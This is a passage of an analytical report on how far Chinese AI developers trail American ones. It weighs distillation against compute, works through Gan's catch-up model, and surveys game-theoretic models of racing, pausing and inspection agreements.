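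The best evidence on its effect comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. To reach the same result without distillation, a developer would have needed several times more compute on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, and hundreds of times more or beyond on MATH, a set of competition problems. The difference between the two tests shows how much the answer depends on what one measures. The students' scores also depended on their size:

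| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's ability in mathematics but scored less than half as high as the teacher in science. Anyone who looked only at the MATH benchmark would think distillation had made large models nearly unnecessary.

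Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, did better than the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers also used methods other than distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI tentatively infers that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of skills.

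Chinese developers have probably collected enough material for distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax had more than 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could amount to 100 billion tokens if each was about 10,000 tokens long. But a follower still needs chips to train on this material and to run its own reinforcement learning. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that a student model's abilities depend partly on the compute available to train it.

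Epoch AI concludes that these methods together probably don't cover a tenfold compute gap, though a big breakthrough could change that. This fits the observed lag fairly well. By the formula above, a tenfold advantage is worth almost 11 months. If distillation saves two-thirds of the compute, the remaining lag is 5.6 months. With the full sixfold saving, it would be 2.4 months, shorter than any lag in Epoch AI's index.

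This supports the Institute for Progress less than it may seem to, because the institute also based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so the two analyses share their best evidence. In those experiments DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI now hide much of their models' reasoning. The evidence is also imprecise. Starting from the institute's 13 months, a twofold saving would leave a lag of nearly ten months and a sixfold saving a lag of less than five, and most of the measured lags fall within that range.

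### Whether distillation explains China's progress

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that distillation does not fully explain Chinese developers' progress, and argued that they also innovate. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation. The White House says Moonshot both distilled American models and trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If design changes, distillation and the banned chips all contributed, nobody outside the company can tell how much each did.

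Anthropic says Chinese developers are close behind partly because of their talent, but also because of large-scale distillation and gaps in export controls. It is best placed to see who is querying its models. But it competes with the companies it accuses and wants stricter controls, and its records measure how much material those companies took, not how much their models improved.

Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that this steady lag fits a cycle of distilling and releasing better than independent innovation. But the formula also predicts a steady lag without distillation, as long as the compute ratio and the growth rate stay the same. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in ability has hardly changed because the gap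 in compute has hardly changed.

A company that gave up distillation would provide better evidence. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One account says he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House, and another says he thought ByteDance would never surpass Claude by copying it. ByteDance has far more chips than most of the Chinese developers that still distil, so if it now falls behind them, distillation must matter a good deal. If it keeps up, the result will be harder to interpret, because its extra chips could be the reason.

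### Which measure of compute fits the lag

Writers apply the institute's 16-fold advantage to different quantities. ChinaTalk applies it to the compute of the top developers, ServerNews to compute for training, and 80,000 Hours to the computing power of the two countries. The ratios for these quantities differ. The table converts several of them into months of lag, using thirteenfold growth. The last column shows how large a saving from distillation and other methods would reduce the lag to 6.5 months.

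| What one compares | US advantage | Expected lag | Saving needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National stock, from Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates | 5 times | 7.5 months | 1.3 times |
| National compute, Freedom Frequency | 7 times | 9.1 months | 1.8 times |
| Budgets of Anthropic and of MiniMax and Zhipu combined, 2025 | Over 10 times | Over 10.8 months | Over 2.5 times |
| Training of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 | About 10 times | 10.8 months | 2.5 times |
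| Institute for Progress | 16 times | 13 months | 4 times |

National chip stock predicts a lag closest to the one observed, but the ratio between the two countries' stocks is very uncertain. If the United States has 72 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and China has between 1.8 and 4.8 million, the United States has roughly three to eight times as much compute as China. The expected lag is then five to ten months, so national stock could account for the whole lag without any distillation. But no developer can use the whole national stock. The AI Futures Project starts from a fivefold national advantage and expects a lead of only three to six months, because America's chips are divided among so many companies.

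A laboratory's compute budget is a more sensible measure in principle, since it covers experiments as well as the final training run. But it doesn't predict the ranking of individual companies well. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, yet its models had fallen behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index by July 2026. In China, Moonshot overtook Alibaba despite having fewer chips. A large budget gives a developer an advantage, but managers can devote it to the wrong models or to serving customers.

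The size of the largest single run is the worst predictor of the lead in the one case with figures. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for o1 as DeepSeek did for R1, though it calls its o1 figure speculative. The formula predicts a lag of almost 11 months, but R1 followed little more than four months after o1's preview. Reasoning was a new method at the time, and anyone who tried it could make easy early gains. The two models also performed similarly on only some tests. Epoch AI adds that the best US and Chinese models aren't always the ones trained with the most compute.

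The observed lag therefore fits either a fivefold compute advantage with almost no help from distillation or a 16-fold advantage with a great deal of help. Stopping distillation would add about a month to the American lead in the first case and double the lead in the second.

Events since the autumn may help to decide between them. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. The defences are unlikely to stop distillation completely, because a customer can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and much of what Chinese developers collect is about programming. The American rule on rented compute took effect only weeks later, on 19 November, so if the lag now grows to nine months, either measure could be the cause.

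The two restrictions should affect different stages of development. Chan expects the loss of distilled data to slow updates to existing models, while the loss of rented chips would mainly delay the large training runs behind new flagship models. Lin cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later because of the compute rule. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. If flagship models are delayed while smaller updates stay on schedule, rented chips probably did more than distilled data to keep China close.

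## A model of how fast a follower catches up

Chinese developers gain from both distilled data and rented chips, but we can't tell from the measured lag how much each contributes. Gan's paper on agreements to pause AI allows a cleaner comparison, though only within a model. In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, and Gan calculates when it catches up with a leader that has stopped.

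### The catch-up formula

In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap *G*. It therefore brings a lot of progress while the follower is far behind and hardly any once it is close:

*Follower's speed = a + δG*

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. The equation is easy to solve for the sum *G + a/δ*, because that sum shrinks at the constant rate *δ*. When the follower draws level, the gap is zero and only *a/δ* is left, so by then the sum has shrunk by a factor of 1 + *δG/a*, where *G* is the gap on the day the leader stopped. The time this takes is:

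*Catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)*

Suppose the follower keeps pace with the leader until the leader stops. Its speed up to that point, *a + δG*, equals the leader's, so its lag is *G/(a + δG)* months, the time it would take to cover the gap at that speed. If the leader carried on, the follower would reach the leader's present level in that time, because the gap would stay as wide and diffusion as strong. Once the leader stops, the gap narrows and diffusion weakens, so catching up takes longer than the lag, unless the follower copies nothing, in which case the two are equal.

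### A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up

The ratio of catch-up time to lag depends only on *u = δG/a*, which compares diffusion with the follower's own research on the day the leader stops:

*Catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u*

In Gan's main case, the ratio is 2, which makes *u* about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start. The 12 months then give a *δ* of 0.133, or about 13 percent of the gap a month.

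The table shows the gap over the year. One unit of capability is the progress the leader used to make in a month, so the gap starts at six units. The follower's own research adds 0.2 units a month to its capability.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Follower's speed | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
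| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six months to close the rest. Over the whole year, about 60 percent of its progress comes from copying.

### What more chips and more copying are worth

In this example, doubling either diffusion or the follower's own research cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2. Halving either one raises it to a little over 16 months. Ending diffusion raises it to 29.5 months, because the follower's own research covers only a fifth of a month's progress each month.

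In Gan's full model, however, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. Doubling its compute cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 10, and ten times the compute cuts it to about six. A 41 percent increase in diffusion would save as much time as doubling compute. A follower that lost all diffusion, and so could no longer copy, could still catch up in 12 months if it had about six times as much compute for research.

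The next table uses the constant-speed formula to compare a large pool of chips with one that is ready sooner. Gan doesn't make these calculations himself. The follower continues at its old speed while it gathers chips, then switches to the larger amount. With no extra chips, it would catch up in 12 months.

| Compute for research | Ready at once | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
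|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 10.0 months | 10.3 months | 10.7 months | 11.2 months |
| Quadrupled | 8.2 months | 8.8 months | 9.6 months | 10.6 months |

Quadrupling the follower's compute six months late sets it back only 1.4 months. The follower does slightly better with four times the compute after six months than with twice the compute immediately. In the early months, most of its progress comes from copying, and whatever it discovers on its own leaves it less to copy later. Extra compute matters most at the end, when the follower has little left to copy.

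This favours size over speed, but it depends on the doubtful assumption in Gan's model that diffusion needs no chips. Under that assumption, a follower with no research compute would still close 80 percent of the gap in a year. If copying also requires chips, as distillation does, extra compute speeds up both sources of progress from the first day, and a delay does more harm than the table shows.

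The leader has also stopped in this example, so arriving a month later does the follower no permanent harm. If the response window were nine months, a fourfold pool of compute would let the follower catch up in time if it were ready after three months, but not if it took six.

### When research speeds up

Gan's full model covers a future period that starts when AI can do all the engineering work in machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets through this period in 18 months. The follower's own research accelerates for two reasons. Its compute doubles every six months, which by the square-root rule doubles its research speed every year. AI also gets better at helping with the research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Diffusion works as before.

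Gan fits this version to the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time. In this fit, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The monthly rate is lower than in the simple version because the follower's own research speeds up as it catches up and contributes a larger share of the progress.

He then weakens the follower in three ways:

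- Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.
- Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months. By the square-root rule, that is what losing 44 percent of its chips would do.
- Halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3 months. This corresponds to compute that doubles every 12 months instead of every six.

In the last result, chip controls that slow a rival's growth but leave its existing stock alone gain the leader only 1.3 months in the first year after the leader stops. Such controls may still matter a good deal over several years.

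A follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion catches up in 4.4 months. Over that time, its research capacity grows from 100 percent to 129 percent of the leader's present capacity. Six months ago, the leader had only 71 percent of its present capacity.

Gan raises the follower's compute and removes its diffusion at the same time, so the fall from 12 months to 4.4 doesn't measure what one follower would gain from extra chips. His intermediate cases are more informative. All the followers in the table are six months behind, and the first four also move at the same speed when the leader stops. The middle column gives compute, calculated by squaring the research speeds in Gan's paper.

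| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Compute that would give the follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

One rival can thus need twice as long as another to catch up, even if both have the same lag and the same current speed. The rival with more chips is more dangerous to a leader that stops, because it doesn't need the leader's new discoveries to keep going. To tell which kind of rival it faces, a government would have to know how much research compute the rival has and how much it copies, because tests of finished AI models would not reveal the difference.

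### A leader that slows down but keeps going

If the leader continues at a reduced speed, *ν*, it adds *ν* to the gap each month while the follower takes away *a + δG*. The gap then moves towards the level at which these cancel out:

*Resting gap = (ν − a)/δ*

If *ν* is at least as large as *a*, the gap never closes. The leader only has to match the follower's own research, because diffusion falls to zero as the follower catches up. If *ν* is smaller than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end point of the race first.

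In the constant-speed example, the follower's own research runs at 0.2 units a month. A leader that slows to half its old speed stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 6 units towards 2.2. If the leader later had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in less than seven months, instead of the 12 it would take if the leader had stopped at once. A leader that slows to a tenth of its old speed loses the lead after about 16 months, only four months later than if it had stopped at once.

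In the full model, the leader can cut its research compute much further. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research is 13.1 percent as fast as the leader's at full speed. By the square-root rule, the leader can match that speed with 1.7 percent of its usual research compute. Since research normally takes half of the leader's compute, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely by devoting just 0.86 percent of its total compute to research. If it devotes only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

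A leader that puts only 0.86 percent of its compute into research would have almost no time to react if anything went wrong. Its cushion is the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. With 5 percent of compute on research, the cushion falls to 4.5 months at its lowest point, and with 2.5 percent it falls to 2.9 months. Even if the leader never slows down, the cushion falls from 12 months at the start to 9.9 months at one point.

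The minimum is probably too low. Gan's model treats capability as a single number, so a follower that matches the leader has nothing left to copy. But a follower like Kimi K3, which is stronger in programming than in mathematics, could match the leader overall and still learn from the leader's mathematics. It would then overtake a leader that advances only as fast as the follower's own research. The leader could also copy from the follower, but Gan's model leaves that out.

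### Where the lag and the catch-up time come from

Both of Gan's targets come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project. The group calls the proposals tentative and says it worked them out in "the better part of a week". It puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. It says catching up would take longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, but it doesn't show how it arrived at a year.

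The first figure fits most of the measured lags. Nobody can check the second against experience, since no leader has stopped. The trend lines for Kimi K3 don't test it either, because they extend progress Moonshot made while American developers were also advancing.

Gan therefore infers the diffusion share from the ratio between two judgements rather than measuring it, and the share changes a lot within the range that the AI Futures Project gives. The next table uses the constant-speed formula, keeping the catch-up time at 12 months and varying the lag. The shares are Gan's, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

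| Lag | Share from diffusion | Catch-up time if own research doubles | Catch-up time if diffusion doubles | Catch-up time without diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 9.3 months | 7.4 months | 67 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 8.2 months | 8.2 months | 30 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 7.3 months | 9.2 months | 19 months |

Doubling research and doubling diffusion have nearly equal effects only because Gan's catch-up time is twice the lag. He proves that, for small changes, the effect of a 1 percent change in the follower's own research is proportional to the lag, while the effect of the same change in diffusion is proportional to the catch-up time minus the lag. With a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion therefore matters twice as much as research if the lag is four months, and half as much if it is eight.

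Because of the square root, a 1 percent change in compute has half the effect of a 1 percent change in research speed. Throughout the four-to-eight-month range, a small change in diffusion therefore matters at least as much as an equal percentage change in compute. Which of the two a government should try to restrict also depends on how hard each is to cut, and cutting a rival's diffusion by 10 percent may be much harder or easier than cutting its compute by 10 percent.

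Gan also applies figures from 2026 to a period that hasn't begun. His model starts roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, and the median forecasts for this from members of the AI Futures Project range from 2027 to 2030. By then the lag could be quite different. Doubling the length of the period to 36 months and refitting the model only raises the diffusion share from 81 to 82 percent.

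### Whether the follower has too few chips

In Gan's main case, the follower does as much research of its own as it could with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. That corresponds to a compute disadvantage of almost 60 to one, whereas most estimates for the United States and China lie between five and 16 to one. Comparing individual companies also gives a smaller gap. The AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and Google about 15 percent, when DeepSeek had barely 1 percent.

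If the square-root rule holds and China uses its compute as well as the United States does, Gan's intermediate cases describe China better than his main case does. A 16-fold disadvantage is close to the case in which the follower has 7 percent of the leader's compute and catches up in 9.1 months. A fivefold disadvantage is close to the case in which it has 18 percent and catches up in 7.6 months. The estimate of a year may therefore be too long.

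China may also get less research out of each chip, for instance because its software is worse or because serving customers takes a larger share of its compute. Or research speed may depend more strongly on compute than the square root implies. With an exponent of 0.73 instead of 0.5, a 16-fold compute disadvantage would be roughly consistent with Gan's follower, but no exponent his model allows would make a fivefold disadvantage consistent with it.

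### The evidence for the square-root rule

The square root is an assumption too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on the same model, lists it among the illustrative parameters. If research speed instead rose in proportion to compute, doubling the follower's chips in the constant-speed example would cut its catch-up time to 8.2 months rather than 10, and pooling would be worth nearly twice as much.

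There is little data to decide the matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, review what economists know about the inputs to AI research. They cite only one attempt to measure how well compute can replace researchers, which was inconclusive, and they found no data on how much compute laboratories use to run AI models for research. They also doubt that anyone knows the right formula for combining researchers, AI and experiments.

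*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead treats the compute used for experiments as the only input that matters, because chips may be scarcer than researchers' labour. Under that assumption, a follower with few chips could not make up for the shortage by hiring more people.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a rule in which progress depends on how many experiments a developer can run at close to the size of the best models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. A follower whose chip supply grows only as fast as frontier models can't run more experiments than before, so its research doesn't speed up as it does in Gan's model. But if the leader stops and its models stay the same size, every new chip lets the follower run more experiments. Under this rule, the follower's chip purchases would be more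 valuable during a pause than during the race.

The paper is a preprint, and Gan is its only author. The constant-speed results are short enough to check by hand, but those for accelerating research rely on simulation code that he wrote with the help of Anthropic's Claude and says he checked. He describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of what the United States or China can do. The follower in his model keeps to a fixed path whatever the leader does. A real government that saw its rival stop might pool its chips and spend more to get ahead, or it might decide it could slow down too.

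## How response time affects the choice to race or hold back

A country has less to gain from a sudden sprint if its rival will respond within weeks than if the rival won't notice for a year. The catch-up equation leaves this out because its follower never reacts to the leader. Game theory can include it because each side chooses its moves with the other's likely response in mind. Economists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would do better by changing only its own.

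### The prize for arriving first

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents an early model of an AI race. Each developer decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the prize for arriving first tempts it to sacrifice more. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, the danger grows when developers know too much about each other's progress. But developers in the 2016 model decide only once, so it can't address what rivals observe during the race, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

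Gan's (2026) model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests how strong the temptation to race could be. Gan sets it up so that three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. They would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests. The laboratories can't respond to each other during the race, because each decides at the start what share of its compute to use for research.

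Harris and Vickers, in two papers on research races published in 1985 and 1987, modeled firms that watch each other's progress and react to it, so a follower may become discouraged or leapfrog the leader. As Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), research in those races doesn't create a danger that both firms share. Neither firm could therefore gain from agreeing to slow down for safety.

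### Racing against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's own game, from September 2026, adds this shared danger. Two firms each choose a speed, from zero to full, and can change it at any time. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady pace, more slowly than a firm advances at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, even if the other firm is far behind. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

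The threshold moves at a fraction *g* of full speed, and a firm is pacing when it advances only that fast. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant *λ*.

If two level firms both race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by *(1 − g)(α − β)*. A firm that takes its rival's speed as given gains more from racing, *(1 − g)α*, because its own choice doesn't make the rival any faster. Comparing these two gains with the risk gives three ranges:

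- If *λ* is below *(1 − g)(α − β)*, the firms would rather race even if they could agree to pace, so only racing survives as an equilibrium.
- If *λ* lies between the two gains, both racing and pacing survive.
- If *λ* is above *(1 − g)α*, only pacing survives.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, if a unit of time is taken as five years, racing adds 40 percentage points a year to the growth of a firm's own profits and subtracts 20 from its rival's, and safety advances at half its full speed. The boundaries between the ranges are then annual risks of 10 and 20 percent. The firms are impatient, discounting future profits by 60 percent a year.

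At a risk of 18 percent, pacing from a level start is worth 2.0 years of current profits to each firm and racing is worth 1.72, so both would prefer to pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down alone until its rival catches up, and then has to race, it gets only 1.70. It does better to race from the beginning unless it expects the rival to slow down too.

Above 20 percent, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even against a rival that never does, because it avoids all risk while it waits at the threshold and the rival needs time to catch up. This is one way a lead makes restraint easier. But a leader already far above the threshold won't wait for safety to catch up, because it would lose too much growth and be exposed to the danger for too long while waiting.

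Faster safety research favours pacing. If safety research advanced at 90 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent, the boundaries would fall from 10 and 20 percent to 2 and 4 percent. Firms would then gain little by racing, since the safe speed would be close to full speed.

### What a hidden lead does to restraint

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that develop models internally and deploy them after a fixed delay. A model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. Both firms have promised to pace, and each will race forever if it sees the other break the promise.

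Suppose a firm needs 12 months to detect that its rival is racing, and a firm that holds back advances at half of full speed. A firm that secretly starts racing then gains six months of full-speed progress before its rival can detect it. The rival then races too, but it can't catch up because both firms have the same top speed, so the cheater keeps its lead until a disaster ends the game. With a delay of one month, the cheater would gain only two weeks, which may not be worth the danger of a race.

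The table applies the paper's formula to the example above, with a constant risk. The last column shows the longest delay at which a promise to pace can still hold.

| Risk of disaster above the threshold, per year | Equilibria when progress is visible | Longest delay that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Racing | None |
| 12% | Racing and pacing | 5 months |
| 14% | Racing and pacing | 12 months |
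| 16% | Racing and pacing | 21 months |
| 18% | Racing and pacing | 37 months |
| Above 20% | Pacing | Any |

In this example, restraint at a risk of 12 percent would survive a delay of six weeks, the time between Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. If a secret Chinese project stayed hidden for one to two years, as Harithas thinks possible, restraint could survive only if the risk were at least 14 to 17 percent. These limits depend heavily on how patient the firms are. If they discounted the future by 30 percent a year instead of 60, restraint at a 12 percent risk would survive a delay of up to 13 months rather than five.

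The remedy that Fudenberg and Koh suggest is to let outside evaluators work inside the companies and report on unreleased models. This would shorten the delay without slowing research. It wouldn't guarantee restraint, however, because with any delay, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, even at high risk. (For the version with hidden progress they use a looser definition of equilibrium, which is why racing survives there at risks that rule it out when progress is visible.)

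### When a rival can't see that you have stopped

*Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier, studies a different delay, the time it takes one firm to learn that the other has stopped racing. In its game, this time is random and stopping is permanent. Until then, the uninformed firm keeps racing, so the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger keeps growing.

If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped racing, neither firm wants to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh show that both may then race until a disaster is certain, even when they would have stopped if each could see the other's choice immediately. With instant news, each firm eventually reaches a point where it would stop even if it were the only one still racing. Each knows that its rival will follow at that point, so it can safely stop first.

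Faster news about a rival can also discourage firms from stopping early. Each firm would prefer to stop second, and it loses less by waiting if it can quickly confirm that the other has stopped. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, a small improvement in monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, and a larger improvement restores it. Two governments that agreed to reveal only part of their progress might therefore be worse off for a time than if they had revealed nothing.

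### An agreement with a time limit

Under Gan's agreement, two countries would pause capability research for 36 months while safety research continues. The danger is again hidden progress. As before, the leader must be able to detect a breach and restart in less time than the follower needs to catch up.

Having enough time doesn't mean that countries will sign an agreement or keep to it. Gan therefore adds a game in which both countries pay for inspections and either can cheat. He assigns values to the four possible outcomes:

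| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 for each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 for each |

These values come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if they both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. If a country races while the other pauses and wins all the control, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2. Gan says the values of survival and control are not based on evidence.

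Without inspections, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, and both get a payoff of 1.0. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts its programme and the cheater gets 1.0. A country that complies gets 2.5 for certain, so cheating is no longer the better choice once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent.

That chance depends on how often inspectors would discover an ongoing breach, *m* times a month on average, and on how many months they have, *w*:

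*Chance of being caught in time = 1 − e^(−mw)*

To reach 32 percent, *m* times *w* must be at least 0.383. More intensive inspections would make up for less time, but they reduce each country's payoff by 27 times *m*. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will accept inspections only up to an *m* of 0.0556, or one finding every 18 months on average. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window of 6.89 months. If inspectors have less time than that, inspections intensive enough to deter the follower would reduce each country's payoff by more than the pause adds.

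Gan's main case assumes that the leader can restart immediately, so inspectors have the whole time it takes the rival to catch up to find a breach. The last column in the table shows what each country gets from the pause after it has paid for inspections. For a country to do at least as well by pausing as by racing, this has to be at least 1.0, the value of a race.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of the pause after inspection costs |
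|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, about halfway through the planned pause. Until then, both countries can gain from keeping the agreement. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but neither country would be willing to pay for them.

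### Why the window shrinks

The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips. With compute doubling every six months, each has 16 times as much after two years. By the square-root rule, a secret programme launched then would do its own research four times as fast as one launched on the first day of the pause.

Extra chips only halve the follower's catch-up time, because they don't speed up its copying. If a follower six months behind copied nothing, extra chips would cut its catch-up time more, from 6.0 months to 1.7. Tests of the rival's models would show no change in either case, so a government would have to track how many chips the rival was installing.

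An agreement can deter cheating even if cheating would probably succeed. With the cheapest inspections that deter the follower, a secret programme would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to, it would succeed 51 percent of the time at the start of the pause. To cut this to 10 percent, each country would have to spend 5.2 on inspections, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that feared a secret programme for reasons Gan's payoffs leave out, such as a belief that its rival was reckless, would have little reason to rely on such inspections.

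The leader must also be willing to restart. Under the payoffs in the table it is, because restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. But those payoffs assume a fairly mild danger. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, while a 36-month pause carries 2.3 percent. With those risks, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join a probably fatal race. The follower knows this, so inspections can't deter it. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough that the threat to restart is believable, but by month 10.4 the inspections cost too much, so the agreement would work for only about four months.

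The game also leaves out false alarms, which could start a race by mistake, and it assumes that a finding becomes public and convinces everyone. A real government might spend months arguing over whether a suspicious data centre proved anything.

### RAND's choice between normal and accelerated development

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a single decision in which each of two countries chooses to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a normal or an accelerated pace. AGI could do most or all human mental work of economic or military importance. In the model, a country accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk, so it needs no additional chips.

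The first country to develop AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the greater danger. Two countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from a half to *x*. A country's reward for accelerating alone, before the cost of the danger, is:

*Reward = (0.5 − x)(A − B)*

With invented values of 10 for *A*, 2 for *B* and 25 percent for *x*, the reward is 2. If the danger lowers both countries' payoffs by 1, each does better by accelerating whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both get 5, although both would have got 6 at the normal pace. If the danger lowers both payoffs by 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5 instead of 6, so it has no reason to accelerate if it expects its rival to hold back. But if it expects its rival to accelerate,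 it will too, because it would get 3 by accelerating and 1 by holding back. The outcome then depends on whether the countries trust each other.

In RAND's game, the two countries start level and have the same payoffs, so there is no leader or follower. Neither can respond to the other because they choose only once and at the same time. In a second version, they choose again every round until AGI arrives. If one accelerates, the other can accelerate from the next round, so the length of a round is the response time.

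Abraham and colleagues don't calculate how short the response time must be, but their formulas allow it. Ignoring the profits that the countries earn from AI before AGI arrives, restraint can survive if:

*Chance that AGI arrives within one round < c ÷ reward*

With a cost of 1 and a reward of 2, that chance must be below 50 percent. If AGI has a 2 percent chance of arriving each month, a rival that responds within 34 months is fast enough. At 5 percent a month, the limit is 13 months, and at 10 percent it is six. A response time that was fast enough when AGI seemed distant may therefore be too slow a few years later, even if the rival hasn't changed.

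Profits earned before AGI arrives can strengthen or weaken this result, depending on whether a country earns more by holding back or by accelerating. The game assumes that acceleration changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. If acceleration also brought AGI forward, the other country would have less time to respond than these figures suggest.

### When a pause is in a country's own interest

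In a May 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. The frontrunner's lead is a single number that combines its advantages in compute, research progress and economic size. Racing improves a country's odds of winning, but if that country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The key variable is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be.

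The next table applies their formulas to the case where the winner takes everything and the more capable country usually wins. The costs are multiples of the value of a safe victory.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | Both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Either both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cost below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
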